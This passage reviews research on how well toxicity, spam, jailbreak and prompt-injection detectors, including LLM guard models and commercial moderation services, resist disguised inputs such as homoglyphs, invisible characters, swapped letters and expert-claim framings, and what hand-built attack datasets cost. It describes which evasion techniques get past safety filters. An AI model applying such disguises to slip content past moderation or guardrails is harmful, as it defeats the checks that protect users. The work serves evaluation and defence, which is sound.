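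Changing the threshold could fix some of these failures, but others require a new detector. On the harmless-looking instructions, ProtectAI's detector had an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing, so no threshold would have helped much. A general-purpose language model that Biswas asked to judge the same texts missed 80.5% of the attacks. Its AUC was 0.909, which means it mostly ranked the texts correctly but the threshold was in the wrong place.

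A threshold set on one collection of harmless prompts can also produce more false alarms on another. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds to allow 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions. One detector then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

### Prompts written for the test

Newly written prompts avoid overlap with a detector's training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models, which are language models fine-tuned as detectors, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The study's authors wrote the new prompts (only Young is named), and Young notes that this may have favoured attack styles they expected to succeed. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public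 prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, 6.5 points.

These gaps are hard to compare, because only 10 of the 145 new prompts are harmless, against 500 of the 1,300 public ones. A model that called everything harmless would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 31 points with nothing learned or forgotten. (The rows of Young's table of sources contain 100 more harmless prompts than its total, but the published accuracies fit the total.)

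A fairer comparison is the share of harmful prompts that each model flagged. Young does not report this share separately for the two sets, but it can be calculated to within a narrow range from the published totals. The exact value depends on how many of the 10 new harmless prompts the model let through.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful flagged, public (estimate) | Harmful flagged, new (estimate) |
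|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's fall remains, and it is far too large to be due to chance, even with a margin of error of about 8 points for 145 prompts. LlamaGuard's 26-point gap almost disappears, since it flagged about a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was equally steady, flagging around half in each. Young suggests that Granite may be the better choice where new attacks are likely. On these figures, though, its advantage over Qwen3Guard on new prompts is considerable only because Qwen3Guard did so badly on them, and it is much worse than Qwen3Guard on familiar prompts.

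Qwen3Guard may have done worse on the new prompts because they are harder, not because it memorised the public collections. Many of them present a harmful request as research or company business. Others are debatable. In one, a customer asks for a late refund after a death in the family, and Young labels this category as one to refuse. People who checked the labels agreed closely with one another, but a guard model trained to recognise dangerous content could reasonably call that message safe. Young accepts that the test cannot prove contamination.

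### Source, attack type and label

A lower score on new data shows that the earlier score was too optimistic for that data, but it does not explain the drop. Differences in labelling are worth checking first. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's detector had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark overlapping with public data and an F1 of zero on requests from JailbreakBench, and treats this as a complete failure to generalise to later attacks. But Fomin found that the same detector flagged 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the direct harmful requests. Its developers built it to find prompt injections, and a direct request for something harmful is not one. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which a version of Llama Guard scored zero on jailbreaks because its 14 categories of harmful content do not include attempts to override instructions.

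Fomin came closest to separating the effect of a dataset's source from that of its attack type, by leaving every dataset in a category out of training at once. Accuracy on jailbreaks was 70.8% with one dataset left out and 69.8% with the whole category left out. For injections hidden in other material, the figures were 62.3% and 61.6%. Training on other datasets from the same category therefore hardly helped on average for these two types, though accuracy on one injection dataset was higher without them. For direct harmful requests, however, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. As with repeated and swapped letters, two attacks that researchers put in one category may have little in common for a detector.

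Leaving an attack family out of training can also be too easy a test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports average recall of 99.98% on families missing from training, with no false alarms. However, all four families share the goal of extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions. The harmless prompts for training and testing also came from a single pool, so a detector that had learned the pool's style would have kept that advantage in the test.

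Adding examples of a missing attack may not fully solve the problem either. Tehabsim and colleagues changed the example attacks that a detector compares new prompts with, and found that better coverage of one attack family could reduce coverage of others. They kept the number of examples fixed, so each added example replaced another. The loss therefore does not necessarily show that the families have conflicting requirements of the kind described in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem.

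Tehabsim and colleagues also noticed that the published examples of one attack all contained the same underlying request. A detector could have learned to recognize the request instead of the attack, so they combined the attack with 850 different requests and tested the same requests without it. DynEscape has a similar strength, because a program applied the disguises to comments from a single source. Its cross-pattern tests therefore isolate the effect of the disguises better than a comparison of unrelated datasets can, but they don't measure how a detector would handle comments from another platform.

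## What users write and how deployed filters respond

In the experiments described so far, a researcher or a program decided how to disguise each text. In practice, users who want to get an insult past a company's filter choose which word to change and how. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 examine parts of that choice, and other studies test publicly available filters.

### Which word people disguise

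A post with every word disguised is hard to read, so people presumably disguise only the words they expect a filter to catch. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) asked three graduates who used social media to read 100 hateful tweets and mark, in order of priority, the three words in each that they would disguise to get it past a filter. The graduates agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

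Aggarwal and Zesch turned the choices into a ranked list by giving each word w the score

S(w) = 0.5 n_1 + 0.33 n_2 + 0.17 n_3,

where n_1, n_2 and n_3 are the numbers of times someone made it first, second or third choice. A program then found the highest-ranked word in each test post and disguised it in 12 ways, such as dropping a letter, swapping two letters, replacing letters with digits, or putting hyphens or spaces between them.

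They compared this list with other ways of choosing words. The table shows how much the F1 score for hateful posts fell, as a share of the score on plain text, averaged over all the disguises and a range of detectors. The posts come from the same collection as the 100 tweets.

| Words disguised | Loss of F1 |
|---|---|
| Every word of more than three letters | 16% |
| One word, from the annotators' list | 13% |
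| One word, from a list of those that most influenced a detector | 13% |
| One word, from published lists of hateful terms | 11% |
| One random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| One random word of any kind | 3% |

Disguising one well-chosen word harms detection about four-fifths as much as disguising nearly every word. The annotators chose words without access to a detector, yet their list worked as well as one made by inspecting a detector's internals.

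Aggarwal and Zesch also conclude that tests based on published word lists underestimate the danger. The evidence for this is thinner, because the gap in the table is only two points and the test set has about 150 hateful posts. On a second collection, with few swear words, the published lists caused a loss of 1% and the list made by inspecting a detector caused a loss of 13%, but Aggarwal and Zesch did not test the annotators' list there.

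The annotators chose only which words to disguise, and the program applied all 12 disguises equally, including the phonetic alphabet, which Aggarwal and Zesch doubt anyone would use outside "Linguistics Twitter". Hyphens and spaces between letters did the most damage, at 17% and 16%, but this experiment can't show how often people use them.

### Spellings collected from social media

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected variant spellings from online posts to find out how people disguise words. Their program, ANTHRO, builds on Soundex, an old method for matching names that sound alike. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, ignores later vowels and gives similar consonants the same digit, so "stupid", "stupd" and "stuuupidd" all have the code S313. ANTHRO also accounts for spelling and characters that look alike, but it still treats some different words, such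 as "maim" and "mam", as variants of each other.

Le and colleagues report that a BERT detector trained with ANTHRO's examples handled human-written variants better than Perspective did. Perspective may not have had the advantage of training on such variants.

A spelling that someone has used somewhere may still look odd in a particular sentence, so Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, had crowd workers check ANTHRO's variants in context. They took toxic comments from Jigsaw's public data, used BERT to find the most telling word in each, and replaced it with a variant. Because repeated letters are so common in ANTHRO's collection, they chose rarer types of variant more often. Five workers compared each of the 2,120 altered comments with the original and had to click on the altered word to show that they had read the comment. After discarding comments in which workers had failed to find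 the altered word, they had 1,707 left, and kept the 1,339 that workers judged to be good examples.

Workers accepted 89% of the variants in which capitals spell out a second word, such as "repubLIEcan", but rejected more than 30% of those with missing letters or special characters. A program that capitalised letters at random would rarely produce such a pun. Programs also tend to apply a rule more heavily than people do. DynEscape's program turned "dumb" into "du,m×b", which is harder to read than it needs to be to make the writer's point.

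People also change spellings for reasons other than evasion. The instructions to the crowd workers mention drawing attention, as in "brooooooo", and making jokes. A detector that had learned to treat repeated letters as a sign of harm would flag "brooooooo" even though it isn't obfuscation.

NoisyHate is more realistic than a dataset generated entirely by rules, but a program inserted the variants into the comments, so nobody wrote the resulting sentences. The workers' judgments also partly reflect their instructions, which gave "coll" for "cool" as an example of a change that people are unlikely to make. People are unlikely to write "coll" as a deliberate disguise, but it is an ordinary typing error, and a detector has to handle those too.

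Collections of public posts also miss those that moderators removed before anyone could copy them, and a search based on sound misses replacements that sound nothing like the original, such as coded expressions. Aggarwal and Zesch left out coded expressions because these depend on readers recognising the replacement and may change the message's meaning. None of these three datasets measures how quickly people replace one coded term with another. Ye and colleagues expect new variants to follow events, memes and TikTok videos, which would make any fixed collection outdated, but they do not estimate how fast.

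### Perspective from 2017 to 2026

Tech Xplore's *Security researchers show Google's anti-internet troll AI platform is easily deceived* (2017) reports that Jigsaw opened Perspective's demonstration site on February 23, 2017. Hosseini and colleagues ran their attack the next day. Their nine sample phrases scored between 79% and 91% unaltered, and between 2% and 20% when the abusive words contained dots, spaces, or repeated or swapped letters. A disguise that worked in one phrase was likely to work in another, so an attacker could build a dictionary of disguises.

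These nine phrases show that Perspective was easy to fool, but they don't show how often a misspelling would succeed. The attacker tries different edits until one works, and Hosseini and colleagues noted that Perspective was somewhat robust to random changes. The failures could still have mattered in practice, because *The New York Times* planned to use the scores to decide which comments to flag for its moderators.

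In 2022, Ye and colleagues tried two of the nine disguised phrases again, along with two examples from other published attacks.

| Change to the text | Plain, original study | Disguised, original study | Disguised, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" to "idiiot" | 84% | 20% | 88% |
| "moron" to "mo.ron" | 80% | 13% | 86% |
| One letter replaced in a swear word | 79% | 7% | 55% |
| Look-alike characters in a politician's surname | 92% | 27% | 74% |

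Ye and colleagues credit the improvement to defences that Jigsaw had added over the years. That is plausible, and Jigsaw may have made Perspective better at reading misspellings in general. But the "idiiot" example was well known, and the demonstration site let visitors send feedback on the scores, so the word may instead have entered the training data. Perspective would then have learned that one spelling without learning the pattern. The retest does not show whether the byte-level model that Lees and colleagues described in 2022 produced the new scores.

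NoisyHate is a better test of general improvement because it contains many spellings not found in the famous examples. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 81.4% of the comments in plain form and 67.2% in altered form. It was the most robust detector Ye and colleagues tried. BERT was next, flagging 55.7% of the altered comments. By this measure, Perspective was much harder to evade than the 2017 examples would suggest, but the altered spellings still reduced the number of comments it flagged by about a sixth.

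All the comments in NoisyHate are toxic, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. The comments also come from data that Jigsaw published, and Jigsaw may have trained Perspective on them, though outsiders can't check this. If it did, Perspective's score on the original comments was too high, which accounts for part of the 14-point gap.

The service also had weaknesses that better spelling recognition would not have fixed. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) tested it on a benchmark of "adversarial semantics", which concerns meaning more than spelling, and found serious failures in several categories of toxic language.

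Once Jigsaw closes Perspective at the end of 2026, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat these tests unless it releases the models.

### Two moderation services on DynEscape

In 2024, Kang and colleagues reported how accurately Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service labelled texts under their nine disguises. Perspective's average accuracy fell from 87.37% on the plain texts to 64.73% on the same texts once disguised, and that of OpenAI's service fell from 83.57% to 62.53%. The table gives accuracy on the disguised texts.

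| Disguise | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | 77.20% | 66.15% |
| Repeated letters | 64.61% | 52.24% |
| Swapped letters | 70.48% | 61.13% |
| Removed letters | 60.51% | 56.49% |
| Homoglyphs | 64.84% | 50.77% |
| Masked letters | 63.29% | 59.35% |
| Slang and abbreviations | 50.93% | 51.00% |
| Expert claim | 66.38% | 84.47% |
| Distractor | 64.37% | 81.14% |

These historical results do not show how often either service failed on real traffic, because every text in DynEscape had already fooled a detector. Kang and colleagues do not name that detector, but it was probably not Perspective with the same threshold, since Perspective would then have got almost every text wrong. Still, detectors often make similar mistakes, so a text that fooled one is more likely to fool another.

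The results for Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from Meta, suggest how strong this effect may have been. Kang and colleagues asked it whether each text was toxic. On the disguised texts, half of which were harmless, it averaged only 40%, while random guessing would have scored 50%. A model can do worse than chance if the program has selected texts for the kind of mistake that model tends to make.

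Perspective was at a further disadvantage because the program had used Perspective's scores to help choose which words to disguise. For both services, a low test score may come from false alarms on the harmless texts as well as missed insults.

The results for individual disguises are more useful than the averages, since both services classified the same texts. When a text opened with a claim to expertise, Perspective lost 21 points and OpenAI's service fewer than five. With homoglyphs, OpenAI's service lost 41 points and Perspective 29. Selection may have hurt one service more than the other, but neither was more robust against every disguise. A dataset built around one service's weaknesses could therefore miss those of the other.

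### Spam sent to real phones

In the most recent test of working filters, from 2026, Salman and colleagues studied spam text messages. They trained their own detectors and also tested three messaging apps with spam filters: Mezo on an Android phone, and SMS Shield and VeroSMS on an iPhone. They left the apps on their default settings, sent them spam and legitimate messages from another phone, and recorded by hand which messages each app flagged. The messages came from a newly registered SIM card, so the apps had no record of the sender and had to judge the text alone.

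Salman and colleagues also submitted messages to three online services, SpamHunter, OOPSpam and Plino. They used services designed for email or general text because they found none made specifically for text messages. For the two services that return a numerical score, they used each vendor's recommended threshold.

| System | Type | Spam flagged | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | App | 92.0% | 4.1% |
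| VeroSMS | App | 76.4% | 13.0% |
| SMS Shield | App | 72.6% | 7.9% |
| Plino | Service | 83.4% | 65.0% |
| OOPSpam | Service | 31.3% | 0.5% |
| SpamHunter | Service | 14.6% | 7.9% |

The services did so badly on this undisguised spam that spammers would hardly need obfuscation. OOPSpam might have caught more with a lower threshold, since it raised very few false alarms, but it returns only whole-number scores from 0 to 6 and limits how many messages a user can submit. The test therefore measures performance at the recommended settings, which may be below the detector's best.

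(Another passage in the paper gives much lower error rates for the services, such as 44.48% of spam missed by SpamHunter, where the table implies 85.44%. The lower figures match the number of errors divided by all messages, spam and legitimate together, so the rates in the table are the ones to use.)

Salman and colleagues then sent the apps disguised spam. The table shows the share that each app flagged.

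| Spam | Mezo | SMS Shield | VeroSMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.6% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Replaced words | 72.5% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| Similar symbols | 66.2% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| Swapped letters | 64.7% | 63.2% | 69.7% |
| Inserted letters | 62.7% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| Deleted letters | 59.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Added spaces | 47.3% | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| Invisible characters | 42.6% | 45.2% | 46.3% |
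| Homoglyphs | 41.2% | 42.7% | 40.4% |

Mezo was clearly the best app at detecting plain spam, but it lost that advantage once the spam was disguised. Deleting letters lowered its detection rate by 30 points, while the researchers' own BERT filter, which had no adversarial training, lost only four. Good laboratory results on light misspellings are therefore a poor guide to how well a phone app will work. The BERT filter did no better than the apps on homoglyphs, which are a weakness in both settings.

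Salman and colleagues tested whether encoding attacks reach the phone intact, using ten messages for each type of attack on each phone, over both ordinary SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact, but the sender's app corrupted the control characters that change the display order. They nevertheless report that the three apps flagged 32% to 37% of the spam with changed display order. It's unclear what those figures measure, since the apps should never have received the attack in working form.

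They also write that every system they tested was vulnerable to disguised messages, but they give no results on disguised spam to support this claim for the three online services.

The test probably understates the protection that most phone users have. Mobile networks block some spam before it reaches a phone, and apps may recognise a number that has sent spam before, but the new SIM card had no such history. The researchers used one SIM card in one country, so results could differ on other networks. As in their training experiments, they disguised only spam, so the test can't measure false alarms on disguised legitimate messages.

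The test also cannot show whether the apps have overfitted to particular disguises, because only the developers know which disguises, if any, were in the training data. VeroSMS flagged 70% of spam with similar symbols and 40% with homoglyphs. Its developer may have trained it on similar symbols but not homoglyphs, or homoglyphs may be harder for it to detect. Salman and colleagues sent their findings to the developers of the apps and services six months before publication, and none replied.

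## What hand-built attack datasets cost and leave out

If VeroSMS misses homoglyphs because its developer never trained it on them, a dataset of homoglyph spam might fix the problem. A program could make one cheaply from already labelled messages, as with DynEscape. But many disguises depend on wordplay or on what readers will guess, so people have to write the examples or at least check them. Several teams have described this work in enough detail for a rough estimate of its cost.

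### From a definition to an agreed label

Building an attack dataset by hand starts with deciding what counts as an attack. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of short test sentences for hate speech detectors. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate and reviewed earlier research, then listed 59 things a detector should be able to do. They kept 29, dropping those that need context beyond a single English text and those where people disagree about the right answer, such as recognising hateful humour. Five of the 29 concern spelling changes: swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces between words, added spaces within words, and digits or symbols in place of letters.

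Röttger and colleagues took three weeks to write 3,901 example sentences, 3,495 of them by filling 460 templates, such as "I hate [group]", with different groups. Templates save time, but they can make training data too easy. For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues asked annotators to type texts into a web page that immediately showed whether the current detector got them wrong. Some annotators entered the same sentence many times with different groups, partly to exploit a weakness they had found. A detector easily learns a sentence it has seen in many versions, so Vidgen and colleagues banned templates after the second round.

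A dataset also needs harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. From the second round, Vidgen's annotators changed texts just enough to reverse the label, for example by replacing a group with "the local council". HateCheck has 11 tests made up of harmless sentences, but all 760 sentences in its five spelling tests are hateful, so a detector that flagged every misspelled sentence would pass all five. In December 2020, Perspective got between 68% and 89% of the sentences right on these spelling tests, and two BERT detectors got between 38% and 70%, but the tests don't measure how many harmless misspelled sentences these detectors would flag.

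Annotators also check whether the examples are believable. HateCheck's sentences are short, and none struck more than one annotator as unrealistic. The checks on NoisyHate, by contrast, removed over a third of its altered comments.

The last step is to agree on labels. Five people labelled each HateCheck sentence, and at least four agreed with the intended label on all but 22 sentences. Röttger and colleagues removed those 22 and every other sentence from the same templates, 173 in total, so that each group would still appear equally often. Vidgen and colleagues sent about one in eleven of their entries, 3,719 in total, to experts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their annotators' agreement was 0.82 in the second round, when they worked from a list of tricks. It fell to 0.55 and then 0.52 once they based their entries on real hateful posts. More of these entries expressed hostility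 indirectly, and people tend to disagree about such texts. Realistic attacks may therefore cost more to label as well as to write.

### People, hours and pay

In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) used the same method to build HatemojiBuild, a dataset for a single kind of attack, hate expressed with emoji. Writers can replace a word or a letter with an emoji, or add one that turns a neutral sentence hateful.

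| Dataset | Annotators | Time | Hourly pay | Texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 10 | 2 weeks | £16 | 3,728 |
| Vidgen and colleagues | 20 | 10 for 12 weeks, 10 for 4 | £16 | 41,255 |
| HatemojiBuild | 10 | 3 weeks | not in the main text | 5,912 |

None of the three papers gives the total hours in its main text, so the cost has to be estimated. Vidgen's annotators worked for 160 person-weeks, with hours that varied from person to person. At £16 an hour, their pay would have been £89,600 (£2.17 per entry) if they had all worked 35 hours a week, or £44,800 (£1.09 per entry) at half those hours. HatemojiBuild took 30 person-weeks, which would cost £16,800 (£2.84 per entry) at the same rate and 35 hours a week.

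These estimates cover only the annotators, not the experts who supervised the work, the engineers who ran the web platform, or the computing, which for Vidgen and colleagues took up to about a day on eight graphics processors for each detector. Kirk and colleagues conclude that large improvements are possible at "minimal financial and computational cost". That may be true for a team like theirs, which already had a platform, experienced supervisors and a detector trained on half a million texts, but a company starting from nothing would have to pay for all of those first.

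Annotators also have to read and write a lot of hateful text. Each HateCheck annotator labelled about 1,330 hateful sentences in one week. Vidgen's annotators each wrote an average of 1,100 hateful entries and also checked other people's. In the last two rounds, they searched for real hateful content to imitate. Eight of the ten HateCheck annotators and 11 of Vidgen's 20 had themselves been targets of online abuse. Both teams followed published guidance on protecting annotators and kept in touch with them through a messaging service. Vidgen's team also held daily meetings. Neither paper reports how the work affected the annotators. The need to protect annotators also limits how many a team can employ, which Vidgen and colleagues give as one reason for keeping their team small.

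When a small team writes a dataset, a detector trained on it can learn the habits of those particular writers. Vidgen and colleagues found that a detector performed substantially worse on text from annotators whose work it had not seen in training, so they took about half of each later test set from such annotators.

### Fewer successes for the same effort

After each round, Vidgen and colleagues trained a new detector on the texts collected so far and asked the annotators to fool it. The table shows how often they succeeded.

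| Round | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | All texts misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the hateful and harmless figures for rounds 1 and 4, but only the order in the table fits the totals.)

In the first round, annotators had to write fewer than two texts for each one that fooled the detector. By the fourth they had to write 3.6, although they had become more skilled. Most of the detector's improvement was in raising fewer false alarms. The share of hateful texts it missed hardly changed after the second round, which could mean that the detector had stopped improving on them or that the annotators were improving just as quickly.

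Training on all four rounds did not prepare a detector for emoji. Kirk and colleagues started with such a detector, and their annotators fooled it with more than 60% of their entries. Its F1 score was 0.85 on the earlier texts and 0.49 on those with emoji. After it trained on the first week's entries, about 2,000 texts, the emoji score rose to 0.77 and the score on the earlier texts stayed at 0.84. The emoji score was 0.76 after each of the next two weeks, so the extra entries brought no measurable gain, though a test set of 593 texts could miss a small one. On the assumptions above, the first week's annotation would have cost £5,600 and the other two weeks £11,200.

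A small dataset produced most of the improvement, which is fairly good news for a team that has to respond to one new attack. But the retrained detectors still struggled with harmless sentences in which emoji replaced letters. Kirk and colleagues warn that annotators can run out of ideas and start writing simple or unrealistic examples, so the later rounds may have added little because their entries were less useful.

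In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how long people take to write text that fools a detector. The detector was meant to block any continuation of a story in which a character gets hurt. Few other studies time this work, though the task isn't content moderation and the attackers could write whatever they liked instead of disguising a given text. Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a sentence that fooled the original detector, and 44 minutes after three rounds of adversarial training, with a margin of error from 31 to 67. A tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements reduced these times to 13 and 26 minutes. At £16 an hour, finding one such sentence without the tool would cost about £5 before the training and £12 afterwards. With the tool, it would cost about £3.50 and £7.

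The increase in the time it takes to find a successful disguise makes it harder for a developer to collect more training data, but it also shows that the detector has become harder to attack. This offers limited protection against users who share what works, because one person can spend 44 minutes finding a disguise that others can copy in seconds.

Many of the sentences the contractors submitted were also not attacks. They were supposed to submit only sentences in which someone was hurt, but other workers judged that just 46% of the sentences written by hand for training and 62% of those written with the tool met this requirement. The detector had been right to let the rest through. Without the other workers' checks, the developer would have trained the detector on thousands of wrong labels.

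### Counting the combinations

Users can combine disguises, so a developer might want training data for every mixture. Each disguise is either present or absent, which means that n disguises can form

N(n) = 2^n − 1

different mixtures, leaving out the plain text. DynEscape's nine patterns give 511, of which 36 are pairs. Kang and colleagues used 2,584 training texts for each pattern. At that size, the nine single patterns need 23,256 texts, the pairs need another 93,024, and all 511 mixtures together need 1,320,424.

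Vidgen's annotators produced about 258 entries per person-week. At that pace, one person would need nearly a hundred years to write 1.32 million texts, and the work would cost between £1.4 million and £2.9 million in pay, depending on which of the two assumptions about hours is used. A tenth pattern would double the total. The 17 rules in the Korean dataset KOTOX can form 131,071 mixtures.

These figures are an upper bound on what nine patterns would require, and the real requirement is probably much lower. Three-quarters of the 511 mixtures combine four or more disguises, and a short insult with that many changes might be unreadable. Limiting each text to three disguises leaves 129 mixtures, which would need 333,336 texts. A detector also doesn't have to be trained on every mixture. Detectors trained on some of KOTOX's mixtures worked on many others, and Kang and colleagues' detector for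 removed letters did well on swapped ones. Each mixture may not need 2,584 examples either, since that is just the number Kang and colleagues had. Where the rules are mechanical, a program can apply them at almost no cost.

However, the bound covers only one language and a fixed list of patterns. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the original tests to ten languages, with 25 tests for Mandarin and 27 for each of the others. The spelling tests had to change for Arabic and Mandarin, where swapping or dropping Latin letters makes no sense. Native speakers wrote all 36,582 Multilingual HateCheck test sentences by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Each language needed about 3,660 sentences, almost as many as the English original, so adding a language meant building nearly a whole new dataset.

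### Whether hand-written attacks generalise

Human-written attacks might be worth their price if they taught a detector something more general than attacks generated by a program's rules do. Evidence from other language tasks is mixed. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either with or without the goal of fooling a model. Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other such questions, but worse on a varied collection of questions from elsewhere. This resembles pattern overfitting, where the pattern is that the questions were written to fool a model.

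Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped too soon, so they collected 20 rounds of examples for judging whether one statement follows from another. Models trained on these made 26% fewer errors on a test set chosen by experts than models trained on examples written without a model to fool. The examples all came from a small set of paragraphs, so it's unclear how far the benefit would extend to new subjects. Twenty rounds at the pace of HatemojiBuild would take 200 person-weeks and cost £112,000, on the same assumptions, for one type of attack.

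Vidgen and colleagues' results suggest that both the number of rounds and what annotators are asked to write matter. They trained a separate detector on each round's data and tested each detector on all four rounds. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the two labels.

| Trained on | Tested on round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
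| Round 2 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

Like the specialised detectors in DynEscape, the detector trained on round 1 has an excellent score on its own data and poor scores elsewhere. The other three also score well on data from other rounds, and the one trained on round 2 beats the one trained on round 4 on round 4's test. Round 1 was slightly larger than the others, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. In round 1, annotators wrote whatever came to mind, and about two-thirds of the entries were hateful. In round 2, they worked from a list of 22 kinds of text, and half of the entries were versions of other texts with the label reversed. Either the variety or the reversed labels could have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

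The detector trained on the first three rounds also got 95% of HateCheck right, compared with 60% for the detector at the start of the project. But HateCheck is not a fully independent test of the later detector. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that it targets similar weaknesses to the list of ten kinds of hateful text for round 2. Three of those ten kinds were misspellings.

A team can also design variety into a dataset rather than rely on annotators for it. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, studied new combinations of familiar phrases. In real posts, some insults occur mostly with particular groups, so a detector may fail to recognise the same insult aimed at another group. They used language models to write roughly 364,000 posts in which every group appeared equally often with every type of expression.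 To keep the number of combinations manageable, they limited the groups and hateful organisations to 40 and each type of expression to 20.

They then trained one model on real posts and another on a similar number of artificial posts, and scored how well each identified threats. The model trained on real posts scored 73.8 on real posts and 56.6 on artificial ones. The model trained on artificial posts scored 73.0 on real posts and 76.1 on artificial ones. Training on balanced artificial data thus helped the model handle new combinations with hardly any loss on real posts. These combinations pair groups with insults and don't involve disguises, but the problem of covering them is the same.

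### Attacks written by a program

The high cost of hand-written attacks matters less if a program can write attacks of similar quality. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *TaeBench*. They collected 25 attack recipes, each specifying which edits are allowed, what order to try them in and how far a text may change. Twenty were versions of ToxicTrap and five were older attacks. They ran the recipes on toxic comments and tweets until the altered texts fooled one of three detectors they had trained for the purpose, and produced 936,742 attacks.

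Many of the altered texts were useless. In one, the program replaced "incompetent idiots" with "capable geeks", which fooled the detector only because the text was no longer insulting. Zhu and colleagues therefore filtered the collection in four steps. They removed duplicates, then texts with bad grammar, then texts that a trained classifier labeled unnatural, and finally texts that a language model and a second classifier did not both label toxic. After each step, people judged a sample of 200 texts.

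| After this step | Texts left | Toxic, in the sample | Natural, in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness check | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Toxicity check | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The filters discarded nearly three-quarters of the attacks for a modest gain in quality. If the samples are representative, about 15,000 of the remaining texts aren't toxic and 37,000 don't read like something a person would write. The toxicity check removed 137,110 texts, but judging by the samples, only about 33,000 were harmless and the other 104,000 or so were toxic to human readers. The estimate is rough because it relies on samples of 200, but more than half of the removed texts were probably toxic. Some of these may have been the most valuable attacks in the collection,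 because developers most need to train on disguises that people can read but both models fail to recognise.

Zhu and colleagues then added the filtered attacks to the training data of two detectors, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and Detoxify. For comparison, they also trained each detector with the same number of unfiltered attacks. A third version added harmless texts that a program had perturbed until a detector flagged them, and a fourth repeated those texts until they balanced the toxic ones. The table gives the attack success rate on toxic test texts and the false positive rate on perturbed harmless ones.

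| Added to ordinary training data | DistilBERT, attack success | DistilBERT, false positives | Detoxify, attack success | Detoxify, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Unfiltered attacks | 16.6% | 76.3% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Filtered attacks | 14.6% | 75.0% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Filtered attacks and harmless texts | 12.7% | 65.5% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| The same, in balance | 16.3% | 53.0% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

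Attack success against DistilBERT fell from 75% to below 15%, while F1 on ordinary comments dropped by only one point. Nearly all of the benefit came from including attacked texts in the training data. Filtering accounted for just two points of the fall in attack success, and it made no real difference for Detoxify.

Zhu and colleagues trained and tested on texts from the same 25 recipes, and they do not describe holding any recipe out. Their test therefore can't reveal pattern overfitting, although they describe the result as robustness against unseen attacks. The starting figure of 75% is also high partly because one of the detectors that the attacks had to fool was a DistilBERT trained on the same comments.

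The test attacks were also fixed in advance. An attacker who adapts to the detector would probably succeed more often, as ToxicTrap did on Jigsaw comments in Bespalov and colleagues' experiment.

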